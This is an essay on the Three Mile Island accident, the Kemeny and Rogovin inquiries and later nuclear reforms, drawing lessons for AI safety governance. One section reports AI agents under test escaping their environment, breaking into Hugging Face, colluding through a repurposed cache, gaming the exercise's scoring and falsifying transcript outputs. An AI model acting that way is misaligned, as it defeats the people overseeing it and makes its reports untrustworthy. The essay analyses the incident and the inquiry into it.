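# Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission and the lessons drawn for AI

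## How the accident happened

The Three Mile Island accident was the partial meltdown of TMI-2, the second of two reactors at a nuclear plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. It is still the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. Within two weeks, President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led a second inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Both inquiries traced the accident to the people and organisations that ran and regulated the plant as well as to its equipment. Writers on AI safety now cite the case as a warning about accidents in complex systems, weak regulators and public backlash.

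### Cooling a reactor

TMI-2 was a pressurised-water reactor. Its uranium fuel, packed into long thin metal tubes called cladding, heated water that pumps drove round a closed circuit called the primary system. In this type of reactor, the water reaches about 600°F, but high pressure keeps it from boiling. It flows through steam generators, where its heat passes through tube walls to water in a separate secondary circuit. The secondary water boils, and its steam turns the turbine. The steam then condenses, and feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generators. If those pumps stop, the primary system can no longer shed its heat through the steam generators, and its temperature and pressure rise.

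A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure in the primary system steady. It holds water with steam above it, and in normal operation it is the only part of the system that is not completely full of water. TMI-2's designers therefore gave the operators a gauge for the water level in the pressurizer but none for the level in the reactor vessel, which holds the fuel. Staff assumed that enough water in the pressurizer meant enough water over the core, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

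A reactor still needs cooling after it is shut down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments of atoms that have already split keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat starts at around 6 percent of full power and is still near 1 percent a few hours later. At full power TMI-2 produced about 2,700 megawatts of heat, so 1 percent was about 27 megawatts, enough to boil away more than ten litres of water every second. Once the water drops below the top of the fuel, the cladding overheats and reacts with steam. That reaction gives off hydrogen and more heat, and eventually the fuel can melt.

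### The regulator

The NRC was only four years old in 1979. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had both promoted and regulated nuclear power since the industry's start. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history that the NRC sponsored but did not control, reports that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened reactor technology to private companies, but that few were quick to enter the industry because coal and oil were cheap and nobody had shown that reactors could compete. By 1962 only six small private plants were supplying the grid.

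In 1963, General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped to start a market, and orders did surge. Plants grew larger, and opposition grew with them. The AEC now had to judge the safety of an industry that it was also supposed to encourage. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975 with much of the AEC's regulatory staff. A different agency took over the development of nuclear power.

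### 28 March 1979

At about 4 a.m. the main feedwater pumps stopped. The NRC still describes the cause only as a mechanical or electrical failure. The turbine and reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the primary system rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to let off steam. These were normal responses. Emergency feedwater pumps also started, but two closed valves kept their water out of the steam generators for the first eight minutes.

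When the pressure fell again, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open and reactor water began to escape through it as steam. Engineers call this a small-break accident, in which cooling water is lost slowly through a small opening rather than through the rupture of a large pipe. The valve appeared to be shut on the control panel because the indicator light tracked the electrical signal telling the valve to close, not the valve's actual position.

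The Kemeny Commission faulted the operators for not heeding other clues, but these clues were poor. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, as it would be with the valve open, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to a hot pipe. The emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not spell out that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve, a backup valve in the same line.

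About two minutes into the accident, the emergency high-pressure injection system came on automatically and began pumping 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary system. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The operators' decision to add less water ruined the reactor, and it followed from their training. They had been taught to hold the water in the pressurizer at a set level and, above all, never to let it fill up. A pressurizer full of water, which operators call "going solid", has no steam cushion left to let them control the pressure smoothly. That morning the level was rising fast. In an intact system, a rising level means there is too much water, and the obvious response is to add less.

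But the system was leaking through an open valve at the top of the pressurizer. As pressure fell, water around the hot core started turning to steam, which took up room and pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, towards the valve. So the gauge showed a rising water level while the reactor was running short of water. A rising level with falling pressure was the sign of the leak, but nobody had taught the operators to recognize it.

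A little over an hour into the accident, the four reactor coolant pumps began to shake because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators switched off two of them, and the other two less than half an hour later. This was also a sensible decision, since the shaking could have wrecked the pumps. But the moving mixture had been carrying heat away from the fuel. With the pumps off, the steam and water separated, the water level in the vessel dropped, and the top of the core was uncovered.

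Throughout the accident, the control room gave the operators little useful information. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off the end of their scales because they were not designed to follow an accident. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem. After an incident in April 1978, one of TMI-2's operators complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility did nothing.

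At 6.22 a.m., more than two hours after the valve stuck, the staff closed the block valve and stopped the leak. They still did not know how little water the vessel held, and water injection stayed off or too low for long stretches of the day. Supervisors and engineers who arrived to help were also slow to see that the core was damaged. The staff did not restore steady cooling until about 8 p.m., when they got a coolant pump running again.

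### The warnings before the accident

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox. Its relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators, apparently trusting the level, interfered with the emergency injection. This did not lead to a serious accident because the reactor was at only 9 percent power, so it had little decay heat to remove, and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

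Babcock and Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other utilities what operators should do in that situation. Thirteen months before the accident, a Babcock and Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that if the Davis-Besse reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that its core would have been uncovered and its fuel possibly damaged. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake, but the agency did not pass that on to the utilities either. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, separately analyzed the problem of rising water level and falling pressure. His analysis reached Babcock and Wilcox, the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the NRC, but again no notice went out.

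Hindsight is a weak reason to discount the warnings that preceded Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse was a real event with the same valve, the same misleading gauge and the same mistaken response, and people in three separate organisations understood what it implied. Some other stories of ignored warnings do deserve to be discounted, because people who search the files after a disaster find memos that predicted it but don't look for memos about disasters that never happened.

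The Reactor Safety Study, commissioned by the AEC and released in draft in 1974, estimated that small-break accidents were much more likely than the large pipe ruptures the NRC concentrated on, and that they could end just as badly. By the time of the accident, American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's probabilities that an accident like the one at TMI-2 "should have been expected during that period".

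### The days that followed

The overheated cladding had produced a lot of hydrogen. During licensing, the utility had said, and the NRC had agreed, that hydrogen would take weeks to build up in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, even after a large pipe rupture. At TMI-2 it took less than ten hours. On Wednesday afternoon the gas ignited, and the pressure in the building jumped by 28 pounds per square inch. People in the control room attributed the spike on the chart to an electrical fault.

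Most of the alarm came later in the week, and misunderstandings caused much of it. On Friday 30 March, operators deliberately vented gas from a tank through piping they knew leaked. A helicopter directly above the plant measured radiation of 1,200 millirem an hour (a chest X-ray gives a dose of about 6 millirem). NRC officials near Washington mistook this for a reading outside the site and recommended an evacuation. Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area.

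Over the weekend a second fear arose, that a bubble of hydrogen at the top of the reactor vessel might explode. Some NRC staff calculated that radiation was splitting water and adding oxygen to the bubble, which would make it explosive. The calculation was wrong because in water so rich in hydrogen, any oxygen that radiation frees recombines with the hydrogen almost at once. Specialists established this on Sunday, but the public had already heard from news reports on Saturday evening that the bubble might explode.

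### The harm

Very little of the dangerous material escaped. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident released 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the primary system alone. Most of the radioactivity that escaped, between 2.4 and 13 million curies, was in noble gases, which are chemically inert and disperse in the air. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people living around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem each, equal to about three days of the area's natural background radiation. Nobody at the site boundary could have received more than 100 millirem.

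The commission's health specialists projected from doses like these that there would be 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the people within 50 miles over their remaining lifetimes. This figure is an average. When a very large number of people each run a tiny, independent risk, the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the chance of exactly k deaths is m^k × e^(−m) / k!. With m = 0.7, the chance is about 50 percent for no deaths, 35 percent for one, 12 percent for two and 3 percent for three or more. So on the commission's own estimate, the most likely number of extra deaths was zero, though one or two would not have been surprising. The estimate also depends on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses. If very small doses do no harm, the correct figure is zero.

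Later studies did not contradict this. According to the NRC, investigations by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh, among others, concluded that the release had negligible effects on physical health. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), reports more than a dozen epidemiological studies since the accident. These results are good evidence against a large hidden toll. The studies could not test the figure of 0.7 itself, because hundreds of thousands of those two million people would die of cancer anyway, and no survey could detect one more death.

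The commission judged that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental distress. But it reported in October 1979, only seven months after the accident. Walker, writing a quarter of a century later, found that anger and anxiety troubled local people long after the emergency.

The commission's early estimate put the total cost of the accident between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, about two-thirds of it for electricity to replace what TMI-2 would have generated. That range assumed that the owners would repair the reactor and restart it by January 1985 at the latest, but TMI-2 never ran again. The commission had warned that the cost would be significantly higher if the owners could not restart it.

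The 1979 estimates of damage to the core were also too optimistic. The commission thought that the cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. One study it considered suggested that at most a few tons of fuel had turned liquid, and another doubted even that. The commission cautioned that nobody would know until someone looked inside. Workers took the head off the vessel in 1984 and removed the fuel between October 1985 and January 1990. About half the core had melted, and some of it had run down to the bottom of the steel vessel, but the vessel held.

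### What the reconstruction leaves open

Investigators could follow the accident almost minute by minute, partly by luck. Babcock and Wilcox had installed a special data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it, though the NRC did not require one. Its data allowed the Kemeny Commission to conclude firmly that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection running at full flow.

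That conclusion is physically correct, and it explains why the commission wrote that operators had turned "what should have been a minor incident" into a major one. Taken alone, though, it implies that the accident was the fault of a few men on a night shift. Pressure traces and valve positions could not show why those men had never heard of Davis-Besse, or why their training had prepared them for a different accident. To find that out, the investigators had to question the managers and regulators.

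## What the Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries found, and the accident warnings AI writers draw

Carter appointed 12 people to the Kemeny Commission, and most had no background in nuclear power. The members included a professor of nuclear engineering, the governor of Arizona, the president of the steelworkers' union and a woman who lived in Middletown. Congress gave them the power to subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath. In six months their staff took more than 150 depositions, which are sworn statements given outside a hearing.

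The NRC, one of the bodies under investigation, hired Rogovin. His team took about 270 depositions, including one from each of the five commissioners who ran the agency.

When the commission first met, everyone was calling the accident a simple case of operator error. MIT Technology Review's *Notes on a Meltdown* (2009) reprints part of a 1980 article in which Kemeny recalled hearing the operators swear that nobody had trained them for what they faced. He did not believe them at first but later learned they were right. One manufacturer's head of training told the commission that his most important improvement was to stop engineers from teaching operators, because the engineers could not make themselves understood.

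### What Kemeny found

The Kemeny Commission concluded that years of operation without harm to the public had turned a belief that nuclear plants were safe into a conviction. Designers had backed up the pumps, valves and power supplies so thoroughly that people in the industry and the NRC thought safety depended only on equipment. The commission called this outlook a "mindset". The equipment was good, but no office at the NRC studied how people and machines work together.

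The rules made this worse. There were so many that utilities, suppliers and the NRC put immense effort into proving compliance and came to mistake it for safety.

To get a licence, a company had to show that its plant could survive a fixed list of accidents, with one further piece of safety equipment failing in each. It did not have to analyse several independent failures at once. TMI-2 had closed feedwater valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading indicator light before the operators made their mistake. The NRC also gave its closest attention to equipment it classed as "safety-related". It left both the relief valve and the block valve behind it out of that class, each because the other was there.

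The analysis focused mainly on the rupture of a large pipe, and the NRC assumed that a plant able to survive that could survive anything smaller. The assumption was reasonable for the pumps, but it didn't account for what operators might do. A large rupture drains a reactor so fast that automatic systems have to do nearly everything at first, whereas a small leak can last for hours, which gives operators time to make it worse.

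Problems that the NRC did notice could wait for years. If a problem affected many plants, the agency labelled it "generic" and could license new plants without solving it. No strict procedure ensured that anyone solved it later. Inspectors relied heavily on the utilities' records and did little testing themselves. Their manual was so long that many did not know exactly what they were supposed to do. People raised safety concerns and sometimes studied them, but often nobody reached a decision on them. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months pressing his worries about Babcock and Wilcox reactors before he got a meeting with two commissioners, six days before the accident.

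The commission also saw signs that the AEC's old job of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC. For example, the NRC was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed.

### Complacency or capture

Most of this is evidence of complacency, the settled belief that existing safeguards are enough, so that nobody pursues a warning. Under regulatory capture, by contrast, a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Such a regulator would have passed on the lesson of Davis-Besse, since a warning cost almost nothing and could have saved TMI-2, a very expensive plant. Jack Devanney's *TMI Lessons* recounts that Metropolitan Edison, the utility that owned and ran TMI-2, sued the NRC for $4 billion for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse. The court ruled against the utility, holding that the NRC had discretion over how much to tell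 the plants and had done enough by listing the event in a routine monthly report.

There is better evidence of capture in decisions that spared companies money or delay, such as licensing plants with generic safety problems unsolved and exempting old plants from new standards. The commission concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. But some of these decisions have other explanations. An inspector with too many plants to cover, for example, will read the utility's records because that is quicker. The commission also showed that the NRC had inherited a sympathy for the industry along with much of the AEC's staff. Such sympathy is capture only in a weak sense, because it falls well short of knowingly trading safety for the industry's favour.

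### Rogovin's diagnosis

Rogovin reported in January 1980, three months after Kemeny. He agreed that the main deficiencies were not in the hardware, but he emphasized management more than attitudes. He wrote that the NRC is "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". Five commissioners shared authority over staff offices that worked largely separately, and nobody was clearly in charge of safety at operating plants.

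Kemeny and Rogovin both wanted to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners with a single administrator who would answer to the president. Kemeny's commission also recommended an outside committee to oversee the new agency, accredited training schools for operators, and standards of excellence that the industry would set and police itself. Before granting any new licence, the agency would check whether the plant needed new safety features, whether the utility was competent and whether local emergency plans were adequate.

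Rogovin wanted an independent board to investigate accidents, better-qualified supervisors on site, and new plants built farther from cities. He relied more on numbers than Kemeny did, and wanted the NRC to use probability estimates to decide which accidents to prepare for. His team calculated that if the block valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, a substantial amount of fuel would have begun to melt. Much of the fuel melted anyway, so Rogovin, like Kemeny, underestimated the damage.

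### Objections to the inquiries

In *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused the commission of being too timid to recommend what its own findings called for. The commission had written that reforms would fail if the same organisations carried them out with the same attitudes. Nader thought this called for a halt to licensing for two years or longer, until the reforms were in place. He reported that most of the commissioners favoured some kind of halt to construction but disagreed on the conditions, and he blamed Kemeny for not brokering a compromise.

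Kemeny answered that the regulators would simply declare the conditions met and lift the halt. This is a poor defence, because the same regulators would judge the checks that the commission proposed for each new licence. However, a halt to new licences would have done nothing about plants that were already running, as TMI-2 was before the accident.

Nader also disputed the commission's claim that the fundamental problems were with people and not equipment, arguing that some machines put an unrealistic burden on the people who run them. The control room at TMI-2 supports his argument. When an operator trusts a light that shows the wrong thing, both the operator and the light's designer have made an error. He also noted that the commission had not considered protecting whistleblowers. This was a serious omission, given how many memos had gone unheeded before the accident.

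Devanney, who wants far more nuclear power, criticizes the inquiries from the opposite side. He accepts that both were factual and apparently honest but calls them "products of the establishment" that were too lenient about accountability. The operators lost their licences for doing what they were trained to do, while the officials who had failed to act on warnings kept their jobs. Babcock and Wilcox settled with the utility for $47 million, and electricity customers paid most of the bill. Devanney would abolish the NRC and have insurers certify plants, because he thinks whoever pays for an accident will work hardest to prevent it.

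Devanney is right that neither inquiry did much to punish anyone, but witnesses who expect an inquiry to get them fired have good reason to say less. He overstates the inquiries' findings when he writes that their main lesson was that nuclear power is unacceptably unsafe. Kemeny wrote in 1980 that the commission had found no problem "that was not curable".

Hindsight is a harder problem for both inquiries because they looked closely at one plant that had failed. Plants that had no accident operated under the same licensing rules and thick manuals, so the inquiries could not show how much each fault had added to the risk. The commission partly admitted this, extending its criticism to the rest of the industry only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical".

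In *Three Mile Island: The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History* (1980), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, compared eight investigations and found that most blamed a combination of equipment failures, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. Their agreement is less significant than it seems because the investigators drew on much of the same evidence. But the GAO also found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had thought most of them unimportant. The GAO's own reports had identified many of the same problems before the accident, so those criticisms were not a product of hindsight.

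### Perrow's normal accidents

The commission wrote that, given the deficiencies it had found, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". It thought people could fix those deficiencies. The sociologist Charles Perrow also thought the accident inevitable, but because of the plant's structure. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that two properties cause some systems to produce serious accidents over time, however well people run them.

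Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. At TMI-2, for example, a leak at the top of the pressurizer made the water-level reading rise. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. In a reactor, decay heat keeps boiling water whether or not the operators understand what is happening.

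Perrow thought the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. People dealing with surprises need freedom to improvise, but a process with no slack needs strict procedures that everyone follows immediately. Extra safety devices don't solve this, because each one adds parts that can interact. The relief valve was itself a safety device. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

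The Davis-Besse incident supports Kemeny's reading. Operators there faced nearly the same confusion, and one of them worked out what was happening in time. If someone had passed on what they learned, the crew at TMI-2 would probably have recognised the leak. Perrow could reply that sharing this lesson would have dealt with one known interaction but none of the unknown ones.

The record since 1979 does not settle the matter. MIT Technology Review noted in 2009 that none of America's more than 100 reactors had had a major accident in 30 years. That is roughly 3,000 reactor-years, compared with a little over 400 before Three Mile Island. If serious accidents had continued at one per 400 reactor-years, we would expect 3,000/400 = 7.5 of them, and the chance of having none would have been e^(−7.5), less than one in a thousand.

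So either something improved or the first accident came unusually early. A rate based on a single accident is very uncertain. Devanney estimates the actual rate at about one release as large as Three Mile Island's, or larger, per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of going 3,000 reactor-years without one is e^(−0.75), or about 47 percent, even if the reforms did nothing.

### The two readings applied to AI

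Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents". He argued that even AI systems built for narrow tasks are prone to such accidents, because they often belong to tightly coupled networks and work in unpredictable surroundings. Other writers imagine a trading algorithm that sets off a financial collapse, or a fault in AI-run air traffic control that causes several crashes.

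Some AI writers who cite Perrow also recommend strict certification for AI in aircraft and medical devices, a remedy similar to Kemeny's. This fits poorly with Perrow's theory, because if he is right about a system, certifying its parts will not prevent accidents caused by how those parts interact.

But Perrow's argument is weaker for AI than for reactors in one respect, because much of the tight coupling in AI systems is a choice, whereas nobody can switch off a reactor's decay heat. A hospital can require a doctor to approve each recommendation, and an exchange can halt trading. Competition may push people to remove such delays, but regulation can address that pressure.

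Some writers on AI risk have drawn a more hopeful lesson from the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Its analysts correctly predicted several details of the Three Mile Island accident, which seemed to show that experts can foresee how a new technology will fail.

This is weak evidence about AI. The study ran to 21 volumes and made so many small predictions that some were bound to match later events. Its analysts examined two reactors, neither from Babcock and Wilcox. They also studied a danger that already worried many people, using methods specific to reactors. They could estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways an advanced AI system might go wrong.

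Even the study's main estimate, about one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, did poorly, since it implies only a 2 percent chance of such an accident in the first 400 reactor-years. The Kemeny Commission had based its gloomier conclusion on the study's figures for small leaks, which are much more common than core damage. A small leak ruins the core only if emergency cooling also fails, and the analysts seem to have underestimated the chance that operators would turn the cooling down.

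### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The immediate damage was limited, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the exercise was scored so that they could cheat.

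Both readings of Three Mile Island fit parts of this case. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments turned an internal software cache into a message board and used it to help one another. The cache, built for a different job, had connected parts that were supposed to stay separate, which is an example of Perrow's interactive complexity. The organisational faults resemble those Kemeny described. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default, and agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Neither reading allows for components that search for ways around the safeguards, as these agents did.

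OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their inquiry was far smaller than the 1979 inquiries into Three Mile Island. Their full report (2026) has the same title as Greenblatt's summary.

| | Kemeny | Rogovin | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | The president | The NRC | OpenAI, by agreement |
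| Time | Six months | About seven months | Six days on the premises |
| Main evidence | More than 150 depositions, documents, public hearings | About 270 depositions, documents | About 1,300 agent transcripts, talks with staff |
| Subject | The accident, the utility, its suppliers and the NRC | The accident, the NRC and the industry | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |

The narrow scope is a bigger limitation than the short time. Greenblatt says the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. Kemeny and Rogovin spent much of their effort on questions like these. Nearly all the data also came from a single week, although agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after it ended.

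OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* addresses some of those questions. It describes an internal investigation into why the safeguards failed, with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, brought in to validate key findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outsiders' report, released the same day, is 91. The outsiders had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

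The investigators had better evidence than Kemeny in one way, because they could read the agents' reasoning as it happened, while he depended on what operators remembered months later. But more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The ones the investigators saw were crude and easy to spot.

Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed to other disclosed limits. The investigators could not question the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also had to use OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, mostly one that had played a small part in the attack. In one case the AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

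One of these readers argued that nobody should call the inquiry independent, since OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time. The investigators took no payment and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Rogovin's example suggests that an organisation can commission a harsh inquiry into itself. But he could question the NRC's commissioners under oath about their own decisions, while the three outside investigators had no such power over OpenAI's executives.

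The same reader wanted the kind of access that the law gives the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes. No law required OpenAI even to disclose the incident. Booth explains that California and New York require large AI companies to report only those safety incidents that could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them.

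## Reforms of the regulator and the industry, and the AI proposals modelled on them

The NRC adopted much of what the Kemeny Commission recommended, but it kept its five commissioners. The utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Proposals for AI now borrow from both the NRC's reforms and the utilities' institute.

### What the NRC changed

Operator training changed most. As the NRC reported in *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989), utilities had to provide a simulator and use it to teach operators to diagnose malfunctions. The NRC's examiners began to focus on how plants behave in operation and raised the pass mark. Utilities also reviewed their control rooms and installed a display that shows the most important readings in one place. They now rehearse their emergency plans with state and local authorities every two years.

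In 1977 the NRC authorised resident inspectors, who work full-time at one plant. The NRC says that after the accident it expanded the programme to at least two inspectors per plant. It also set up an office to study reports from operating reactors, a job that nobody had done properly after the Davis-Besse incident of 1977.

By 1985, utilities had finished 84 percent of the tasks in the NRC's post-accident plan at the 51 plants covered by the GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985). That is real progress, but Kemeny had warned against mistaking evidence like a finished list of tasks for safety.

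The agency's leadership changed much less. Four of the five commissioners refused to support replacing themselves with a single administrator. Carter settled for a plan that took effect in 1980 and gave the chairman more authority over the staff. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill to create a single administrator, but the House did not act on it, and five commissioners still run the agency.

Carter set up the outside oversight committee that Kemeny wanted, under Governor Bruce Babbitt of Arizona, who had served on Kemeny's commission. The government abolished the committee after it issued a report on licensing in July 1981. The government never created the independent accident board that Rogovin wanted. In 1985 a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory recommended a safety office established by statute, but the NRC decided that its existing investigations were good enough.

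### How the utilities police one another

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The chief executives of the member companies hear one another's grades at a closed meeting, which puts peer pressure on those whose plants are badly run.

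The grades also affect what a utility pays the industry's mutual insurer. Insurers now use INPO's standards in deciding whether to cover a reactor, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

INPO keeps its reports confidential because people talk more freely to visitors who will not publish what they hear. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from the public. The drawback is that nobody outside the industry can check whether a plant deserves its grade.

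The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, gives each company a financial stake in the safety of the others. For each large reactor, the operator carries $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the maximum total is about $15 billion.

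In 1979 the maximum was only $5 million per reactor, and the claims from Three Mile Island were small enough for ordinary insurance to cover. So money alone cannot explain why the utilities cooperated so quickly.

The political scientist Joseph Rees gave a broader explanation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Executives believed that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and the NRC against every reactor in the country. Even a careful utility could lose its plants because of another's mistakes, so each had a reason to pay attention to how the others behaved.

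Rees also showed that peer pressure has limits. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

### The record after 1979

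American reactors became far more reliable. According to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, significant events, such as degraded safety equipment or a shutdown with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, fell from more than 500 a year (more than five per reactor) to about 50 (about one per reactor every two years). The total radiation dose to workers fell by more than 80 percent.

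These figures start six years after the accident, so they provide no comparison of the industry before and after it. They may also overstate the improvement, because dozens of reactors started up in the 1980s and new plants tend to shut down more often while their staff find the faults.

The figures also don't separate INPO's influence from the NRC's, because both began pressing the same plants at about the same time, and every utility with a reactor joined INPO, which left no outsiders for comparison. Operators were gaining experience too. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple scram costs about $10 million, so companies had good financial reasons to avoid them. Those reasons grew stronger in the 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition.

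In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is some evidence in INPO's favour, but any such model has to assume how the plants would have performed without INPO.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Over several years, leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the water, and if it had burst, the reactor would have started losing coolant.

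This time, the system for sharing warnings had worked. Another plant had found cracks in the same part of its reactor, and the NRC had asked plants with similar reactors to check theirs. NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner money. This finding is stronger evidence of regulatory capture than most of what the Kemeny Commission found.

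Neither the resident inspectors nor INPO's visiting teams had caught the corrosion. The falling number of scrams could not have revealed it, since a reactor can run smoothly while acid corrodes its lid. Three years earlier, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) that the NRC left serious safety problems unresolved for years in deference to the industry.

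### Loosening the rules

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to dose even at very low doses. The order cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows, whereas the Kemeny Commission had wanted to strengthen it.

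The order names AI as one of the industries that new reactors would power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the industry's demand for electricity is eroding nuclear safety rules. The demand clearly adds to pressure on the rules that already existed. Nuclear companies had complained about slow licensing for decades, and Congress passed a law to speed it up in 2024.

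The NRC also plans fewer inspections at operating plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If Rees was right that INPO draws its strength from the NRC, cutting NRC inspections because of INPO's reviews could weaken INPO as well as the NRC.

Joining INPO is also voluntary, and new companies are hesitating. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo, which has backing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit.

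Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors and most of the newcomers have never built a reactor. But many of these startups were founded by technology entrepreneurs, and they resemble AI companies more than the utilities of 1979 did. Their reluctance suggests that AI companies would also be reluctant to accept intrusive inspections voluntarily.

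### Whether AI has INPO's advantages

INPO had four advantages. Its members shared the cost of one another's accidents, and a regulator could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice. The plants were also similar enough to grade on one scale, and their owners hardly competed.

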